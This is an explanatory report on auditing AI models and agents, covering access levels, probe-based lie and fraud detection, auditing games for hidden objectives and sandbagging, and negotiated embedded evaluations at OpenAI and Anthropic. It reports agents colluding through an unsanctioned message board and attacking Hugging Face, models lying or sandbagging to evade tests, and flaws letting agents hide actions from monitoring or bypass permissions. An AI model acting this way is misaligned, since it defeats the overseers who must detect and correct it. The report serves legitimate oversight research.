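Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access, which lets auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, is insufficient. Outside auditors of the leading closed models worked almost entirely this way at the time. Casper and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on earlier studies. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only the final reply also can't tell whether the model behaved well or a filter blocked a bad answer.

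One example is testing whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can compare many pairs of replies and report finding no difference. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user as conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, it probably won't adjust its answers in untested conversations either. This is stronger evidence, although an auditor who finds no such representation may have used too weak a tool.

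Casper and colleagues conceded that black-box attacks on language models were already competitive with white-box ones, and that tools for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on an openly available model, then tried them on the closed ones. An outsider can therefore sometimes get the benefits of white-box access by working on a different model.

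*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more moderate position. It treats black-box access as the minimum, because such access provides evidence about the actual system under audit, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because an operator could send testers to a different version of its agent or return an answer that the model never gave.

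Companies also had an interest in the dispute. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they had not measured the difference between the approaches either.

### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from access, data and computing power. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer one question about another model. They varied access by starting with the model's output and adding hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output) one at a time. They measured data by the number of queries or recorded conversations the auditor has, and computing power by the size of the probe.

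For each of three audit tasks, the researchers trained probes for every combination of the three resources and scored them on cases not used in training. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

| The auditor's question | Models audited | Data | Probe size, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
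| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen) | 100 to 3,000 conversations | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. In the fairness task, each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which represented the person's group. The researchers had trained some classifiers to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently, so they knew, for each classifier, the true gap in how it treated the groups.

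Data and compute mattered more than access for this task. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the hidden layers by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has the relevant information.

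Giving an auditor more access or other resources can't settle some disputes about fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted that people would reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, which requires risk scores to be equally accurate for each group. An auditor with full access to COMPAS would still have had to decide which definition to use.

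### Manipulated answers and lies

In the second task, the developer cheats by swapping inputs. When an auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, the developer returns the model's answer to a similar input that it classified the other way. The researchers chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident, so that the false answer would look normal.

For this task and the next, they scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher for suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or compute. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to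 the input added 0.05. With full access, the probes scored about 0.69. Probes given more than the predictions improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model.

The researchers also tried a careless version of the fraud, in which the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model's raw score usually showed low confidence on such inputs, so an auditor who could see that score could detect the fraud almost perfectly. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how hard the developer tries to hide the fraud.

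For the third task, the researchers used recorded conversations in which a language model judged whether simple statements were true. In some, the model had a hidden instruction to deceive the user. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Access mattered most here too, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised the average score by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 conversations added about 0.17 for probes without hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes with them. With one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, the average score was 0.98.

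When lies are rare, a detector with a score of 0.98 could still flag far more honest replies than lies. Such a detector might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, it would catch 93 of them but also flag 6,993 honest replies, and somebody would have to review all 7,086.

### When data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when an auditor can trade one for the other without making the audit worse. They show this with level curves, each of which joins combinations of resources that produce the same score.

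On Gemma, for example, an auditor with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer scored 0.930 on average. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, the auditor saw only the text of the replies and some information about the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and scored 0.932. If Gemma's developer refused to open a hidden layer, it could instead offer 30 times as many conversations, and the auditor would do about as well.

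| Model | 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |

The same trade of access for more data would help an auditor of Mistral but harm an auditor of Llama or Qwen, because with those two models no amount of data in the study made up for the missing layer. A regulator who tested only Gemma would therefore be wrong to let every developer substitute data for access.

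The gap on Llama and Qwen may be partly due to the data. The largest sets contained more conversations about the same few hundred statements, and an auditor with 3,000 conversations about 3,000 different statements might have done better. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere. This finding about compute is also narrow, and is weak evidence about whether having a powerful AI system read an agent's logs would help.

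### New kinds of lies

The lie detectors did much worse on lies unlike those they were trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model picked the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user had hinted at a harmful purpose. On these lies, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing.

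More access sometimes lowered scores. Llama's score on the same multiple-choice lies was 0.57 when the probe had only the text and word probabilities, and lower when the researchers added the hidden layers. Extra data also tended to lower the scores of probes with access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

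In another test, models claimed not to know the answer to a dangerous question. With full access, a probe scored 0.87 on Qwen, but the score fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only replies that denied knowledge. Many of the honest replies they removed were simply "yes", so the probe had apparently relied a good deal on the wording.

An auditor is usually looking for a problem that nobody has described yet, so these results are closer to real audits than the 0.98. Full access still beat the reply text alone on most of the new lies, but the results show that an auditor with excellent access can still be using a tool that detects the wrong thing.

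### Auditing games

Researchers can also study access by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game of this kind, from the paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

The successful team in this game had two advantages: the weights, which give white-box access, and the training data, which is outside-the-box material. The comparison cannot show which one made the difference, though people often treat it as support for white-box access. A single team's failure also doesn't show that the task was impossible from outside.

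A larger study seems to contradict this finding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

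With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. Each used a second AI model to write a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. The same techniques without the second model did no better than chat, so most of the improvement seems to have come from using more varied prompts.

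White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. Several of the white-box tools examined the model's reactions to 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools used prompts written for the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to benefit from tools that had surfaced useful evidence, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't work out what the evidence meant. A more capable investigator might have learned more from the model's internals.

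Black-box access in this study also included more than the hypothetical retailer's customers would have. The investigator could write the model's system instructions, and some tools let it choose the opening words of the model's reply. Someone who emails the retailer's support agent can do neither. The result is therefore more encouraging for an auditor whom the operator allows to query the model directly than for one who works entirely from outside.

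All 56 models were concealing something, so the study could not measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model that wasn't. A game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include such models. It asked a team of auditors to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during tests. Two of the five were sandbagging.

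In the first phase, the auditors could query the models and examine their internals. After up to 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. In the second phase, they could also train the models further. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

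The opposing team built these models to mislead the auditors, so the game resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a search for accidental faults. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models (counting a practice round) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how reliable any method is. Still, the auditors' access was not enough, even though it was far more than most outside reviewers get.

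### From models to agents

None of these experiments varied what an operator shares about a deployed agent, such as its policies, permissions or logs. Goyal and colleagues leave documentation and logs to future studies. The language models they audited answered single questions and had no tools.

The experiments do support the more general idea that extra queries help when the thing an auditor wants to measure affects the model's outputs, as the fairness gap does. When it doesn't affect the outputs, as with the manipulated answers, extra queries don't help, and the auditor needs access to something else. The same is true of the retailer's over-broad account as long as the model never requests a stranger's order.

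Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it should provide. That seems sensible, but auditors also need the right kind of access. To audit the retailer's account, they need a list of its permissions, and access to the model's hidden layers would not help.

Access may also have diminishing returns in audits of agents. Seeing the account's permissions may give a reviewer most of what they need, and a fifth policy document may add very little. These studies don't show whether this is true, because a hidden layer has little in common with a policy document.

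Ordinary software is a closer comparison, because reviewers can read its source code or attack the running program. Casper and colleagues liken a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its code. The analogy is stronger for an agent's configuration than for a model, because a reviewer can read a rule that limits refunds to £100 and know what it does, while nobody can read billions of weights that way.

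An auditor who can read the code still needs to attack the system from outside, because attacks and internal reviews may find different flaws, as the attack on McKinsey's platform suggests. A useful experiment would count the flaws found only by attacks, only by internal review, and by both.

For example, researchers could build several copies of the retailer's agent and plant 50 flaws in them, some in the permissions and some in how the model handles hidden instructions. An outside team would get only an email address, and an inside team would get the configuration and logs. Suppose the outside team found 20 flaws and the inside team found 35, including 12 that both found. Together they would have found 43, so outside testing would have added 8 that the inside team missed. If the inside team had also found all 20, outside testing would only have confirmed some of its findings.

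The experiment should include some agents without flaws, to measure how often each team raises a false alarm, and should give the teams the same amount of time. It should report permission flaws and model flaws separately, because an inside team might find nearly all of the permission flaws but few of the model flaws, and a single total would hide that difference.

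## Who sets the terms when the operator cooperates

Someone who tests an agent from outside decides what to try, when to stop and what to publish. A reviewer who wants to read the agent's permissions and logs has to negotiate all three with the operator. Suppose the retailer invites a reviewer in for three days. It asks for a review of refunds but not of email, chooses which conversations the reviewer will read, and keeps the right to remove confidential passages from the report. The retailer may have a decent reason for each condition, but the report could be accurate and still omit that the support agent can open any customer's order.

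Some critics conclude that a reviewer who accepts such conditions is no longer independent. The usual reply is that reviewers would see nothing if they rejected every condition. Much depends on the details of the agreement, which outsiders can rarely read. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful exception.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

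These were internal agents taking a cybersecurity test, not deployed agents. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how a shop's support agent would behave. The terms are relevant more widely because any operator could ask for similar ones.

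The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- whether they collaborated;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

The first six resembled questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

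OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the internal software service involved, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened. The scope excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat, which a customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's security would probably have asked about first.

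The team made three visits, for a total of six days instead of the planned two.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence, because it did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
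| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The transcripts covered nearly all the agents that had used the main message board |

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the team randomly sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the team had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board. The team then traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in its collection.

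Between the first two visits, the team had offered OpenAI a choice between providing much broader data and having the team continue with what it had and describe the gaps publicly. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the rest. It reversed that decision after the next draft stated that the transcripts might be missing important events. The prospect of that limitation being published may have contributed, although OpenAI had also had another week to collect the data.

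The researchers could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, so that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could therefore read what the model had done but could not test it in new situations.

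### Redactions and incentives

OpenAI let the team describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so the team paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

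That statement lets readers distinguish a report that lost a few technical details from one that lost its main finding, which they could not do from an unexplained black bar. Readers still have to trust the team's judgement of what was important, because they cannot see the removed text.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the team changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and the team knew that its report could discourage those companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. Wijk and colleagues admit that this pressure affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

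A reviewer who hopes to be invited back can lose some independence even if no one offers money or makes a threat. The reviewer has a reason to choose the milder of two accurate sentences, and readers can't tell where that happened. Still, the published report contains a good deal that is unfavorable to OpenAI. For example, the team found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

One objection is that an investigation starting in late June could not explain habits the agents had already shown in May, so the team should have demanded the earlier records and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused, because its name lent credibility to a partial account. The team's defence is that it stated its exclusions, including how the behaviour arose in training, and that involving outsiders early set a valuable precedent. If it had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents'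 actions. This is a good answer to the charge that the team should have stayed away, but a weaker one for anyone who wanted to know why the agents behaved as they did.

The team also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It accepted no fee but used OpenAI's models free of charge for the analysis. Most transcripts were too long to read in full, so the team had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, do much of the reading. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. It also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was summarising.

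### A design for embedded assessments

METR tried working inside a developer in its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic. In September, Charnock and colleagues proposed how leading AI developers could make such embedded assessments routine, on terms that the developer and assessor agree to beforehand.

The starting point is access parity, which means evaluators get the same access to systems, documents and people as the developer's staff who do similar work, such as internal risk assessors. Developers should grant requests for further relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, in which case they should tell the evaluator the reason.

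Parity gives both sides a standard for settling arguments over access. If the retailer's security engineer can list the rights of the agent's account, the reviewer should be able to list them too. But parity gives the reviewer no more access than the retailer's employees have. If none of them can see how the rented model handles an email internally, parity won't help the reviewer see it.

An assessment can run for a fixed period, until the evaluators finish an agreed set of tests, or continuously. A fixed period is easy to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time, as the Hugging Face team would have if OpenAI had held it to two days. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because developers change their internal systems often. They compare it to nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Until continuous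 assessment is feasible, they would accept periodic visits that last as long as the work requires, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest rotating them or having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. A retailer with one support agent would not need a permanent reviewer. It might manage with an annual visit and another whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

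Charnock and colleagues also consider unannounced visits, which are routine in British food hygiene inspections. A surprise visit makes it harder for an operator to tidy up beforehand, but it leaves the operator little time to vet the visitors, prepare their laptops or find the engineers who can answer their questions.

They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the others.

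The terms could also include an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing that an assessment took place. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would distort what the public reads. If evaluators assessed ten companies and the four with the worst results used the clause, the public would see reports only on the six that did better.

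Serious findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, if those routes had failed, evaluators could go to a government body. At the retailer, a reviewer who found the over-broad account would tell the head of security first, then go to the board if the account could still open every order a month later.

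### Why operators refuse access

Operators have real reasons to keep reviewers out. Charnock and colleagues describe ways, often borrowed from other industries, to reduce most of the risks of letting them in. Many of these would work for an ordinary business, but all of them make the review a little harder.

| Concern | What could happen at the retailer | Possible arrangement | Cost to the review |
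|---|---|---|---|
| Security | An attacker steals the reviewer's login | A company laptop in a supervised room, with read-only access that expires after the visit | The reviewer can't use their own tools, and staff can see what they look at |
| Trade secrets | The reviewer learns how the retailer detects refund fraud, then joins a competitor | A confidentiality agreement, no copies off site, and a waiting period before such a move | Fewer people want the job |
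| Privacy | The reviewer reads customers' addresses and complaints | Codes in place of names, and a check on anything that leaves the room | Poor masking can hide the error the reviewer is looking for |
| Liability | A court orders the reviewer to hand over notes about a leak | An agreed procedure for legal demands, and a promise not to sue over testing within the scope | Lawyers may take weeks to agree the wording |
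| Staff time | Engineers spend days answering questions | A standard contract and one person to coordinate the visit | That person may filter what the reviewer hears |

The security concern is partly a reason to have reviewers work on site. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weak. A supervised room avoids that risk, so the operator can safely show more. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are examining, with read-only access to its systems.

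Trade secrets are a harder problem because reviewers can't forget what they have learned. They may also overhear conversations that have nothing to do with the review. Yet companies in American patent cases share secrets with their opponents. One side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the lawyers' offices. They may not remove copies, and every inspection is logged. If companies that are suing each other can do this, an operator and a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement probably can too.

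The retailer's privacy arrangement needs some care because the reviewer wants to find conversations in which the agent opened an order that wasn't the customer's own. Deleting every name would hide that mismatch, but a program could instead give each customer a consistent code. The reviewer could then see that customer 4821 asked a question and the agent opened customer 977's order, without learning who either of them is.

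No contract removes the legal risk entirely. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to legal and reputational risks they could avoid by refusing. They argue that developers will largely have to accept those risks, because a review that could never find anything embarrassing would not be worth having. This is reasonable, but it may not persuade a company's lawyers when the company is free to decline.

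### Agreements and first reports in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

The first published results from a broader assessment at OpenAI came from work that began before either promise. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were escorted and used laptops that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,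 to bypass its security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redacted material. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. Despite their deep access to OpenAI's systems, they could therefore tell the public less than the Hugging Face team, which published its evidence at length. An operator may offer more access in exchange for more control over publication, so a reviewer should negotiate the two together.

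On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to an accord OpenAI had signed at the White House, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees say |
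| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results | One training run; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

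The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of the four organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

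OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on its approved list.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but isn't on the approved list. Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in May. Apollo may publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also makes an employee's statement much less useful unless OpenAI confirms it.

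Apollo has better terms on redaction than the Hugging Face team had. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect what readers can assess. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. According to thezvi, they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They may resent OpenAI, but they also know how it deals with evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had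 made his promise. Even if they were justified, the dismissals may also make remaining employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Who pays the evaluator

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that it had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) promises access comparable to an employee's and says that embedded evaluators can verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

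For now, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports Anthropic's view that in the long term, funding should come from governments or a shared pool. The article also reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day of the announcement, arguing that a company developing leading AI models should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on their findings.

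The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has set similar minimum conditions. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on results.

Direct payment would not breach these conditions if Accenture received the same fee whatever it found. The companies' other business together is a bigger problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh assessment of Anthropic's models could hurt that business. Accenture may still do excellent work, but the arrangement appears to fail the condition about commercial ties. However, ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns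 with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also plans to work with other evaluators and was in talks with METR about assessments that METR would fund itself.

Critics have also questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses funding but not personal ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past connections to a leading developer would be impractical, and that evaluators should disclose and manage these connections.

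An operator may edit an evaluator's text even when it isn't paying for the evaluation. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

The retailer would normally have to pay its reviewer, because nobody else has much reason to. It could reduce the conflict of interest this creates by agreeing on a fixed fee in advance and choosing a firm that sells it nothing else. A reviewer who also sells software for restricting agents' permissions has an incentive to find that those permissions are too broad.

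### Voluntary access, contracts and laws

Voluntary access can work well when the operator wants to know about its flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that customers were using. OpenAI gave the testers early access so they could learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked in about half of attempts, giving the testers control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and letting them impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

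An operator that offers access voluntarily can narrow, delay or withdraw it. A contractual audit right is firmer because the customer can go to court if the operator refuses. A retailer, for example, could ask the supplier of its order system for a clause that permits an inspection once a year and after any serious incident, lets the retailer choose the auditor, and lists the only grounds on which the supplier may withhold records.

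Such a clause benefits only the parties that signed the contract, and only if they had the bargaining power to get it. A large bank may be able to insist on one, but a shop that rents a model on the developer's standard terms probably can't. The shop's customers have no contract with the developer.

Some laws make up for weak bargaining power by requiring audit clauses. Under European and British data protection law, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf must allow audits, including inspections, by its client or an auditor the client appoints. This covers ordinary operators, so the retailer could use it to examine how a supplier handles the addresses of the retailer's customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions.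 In practice, a supplier may offer its latest SOC 2 report in place of an on-site visit.

The newer laws on AI audits mostly apply to developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But the developer still hires the auditor, and the audit requirement does not by itself guarantee the auditor employee-level access.

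The EU has stronger powers over developers. Its voluntary Code of Practice commits companies that sign the safety chapter to using qualified independent evaluators. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk from one of the most capable models, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

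| Basis for access | Whom it reaches | Who can insist on it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Any operator or developer that agrees | Nobody | The host can narrow or end it |
| Contractual audit right | A supplier that accepted the clause | Its client | Only what the clause covers |
| EU and UK data protection law | Ordinary operators and their suppliers | Clients and regulators | Personal data only |
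| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | Financial firms and regulators | One industry |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers only | The state | The developer hires the auditor |
| EU AI Act powers over general-purpose models | Developers of those models | The European Commission | The model, not a customer's configuration |

Neither SB 315 nor the Commission's powers over general-purpose models would bring an auditor to the retailer. The data protection regulator could investigate the agent's account, because an account that can open any order puts customers' personal data at risk. The regulator would have much less reason to look at the missing limit on £99 refunds, because the money at risk there is the retailer's own.

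## Setting the scope of an audit from public summaries alone

Most people who want to know whether an agent is safe have no right to inspect it. They may find a help page, a security page and perhaps a certificate. A desk review relies only on documents like these and any answers the operator gives. It can identify what the operator has claimed, which claims an outsider could test, and what evidence a full audit would need, but it can't show that the agent is secure.

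### What developers publish about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, records 45 fields of information about each of 30 agents, such as the model it uses, the actions a user must approve, and any testing by outsiders. Staufer and colleagues used public documents, websites, papers and demonstrations. They opened accounts where they could, to look at the interfaces, but did not run experiments. The entries describe what was public on 31 December 2025.

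Seven researchers each handled particular fields across the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (about 17%), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). They found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, while only five agents had no documented compliance standards. The third-party testing field excluded general compliance audits, so a company with a SOC 2 report could still have nothing in that field.

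The safety figure slightly overstates how much companies leave out. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and the researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. The other 22 agents probably account for 22 of the 135 empty fields, even though a developer whose agent has had no incidents has nothing to disclose. Without that field, 113 of the remaining 210 safety fields would be empty, which is still 54%.

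The University of Cambridge's press release of 20 February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 empty fields instead of the paper's 227, and known incidents for five agents instead of eight. The AI Agent Index website also gives 227. The press release may describe an earlier version of the data, but it doesn't say so. The index's *Further Details* page invites corrections, so anyone who cites an entry should recheck the website and note the date.

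### Missing information and confirmed absence

The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something did not exist. For example, the entry for outside testing of an agent is "None found" if a search turns up nothing, though the developer may have commissioned a test and kept the report private. The entry is "None" if the developer states that nobody outside the company has tested the agent.

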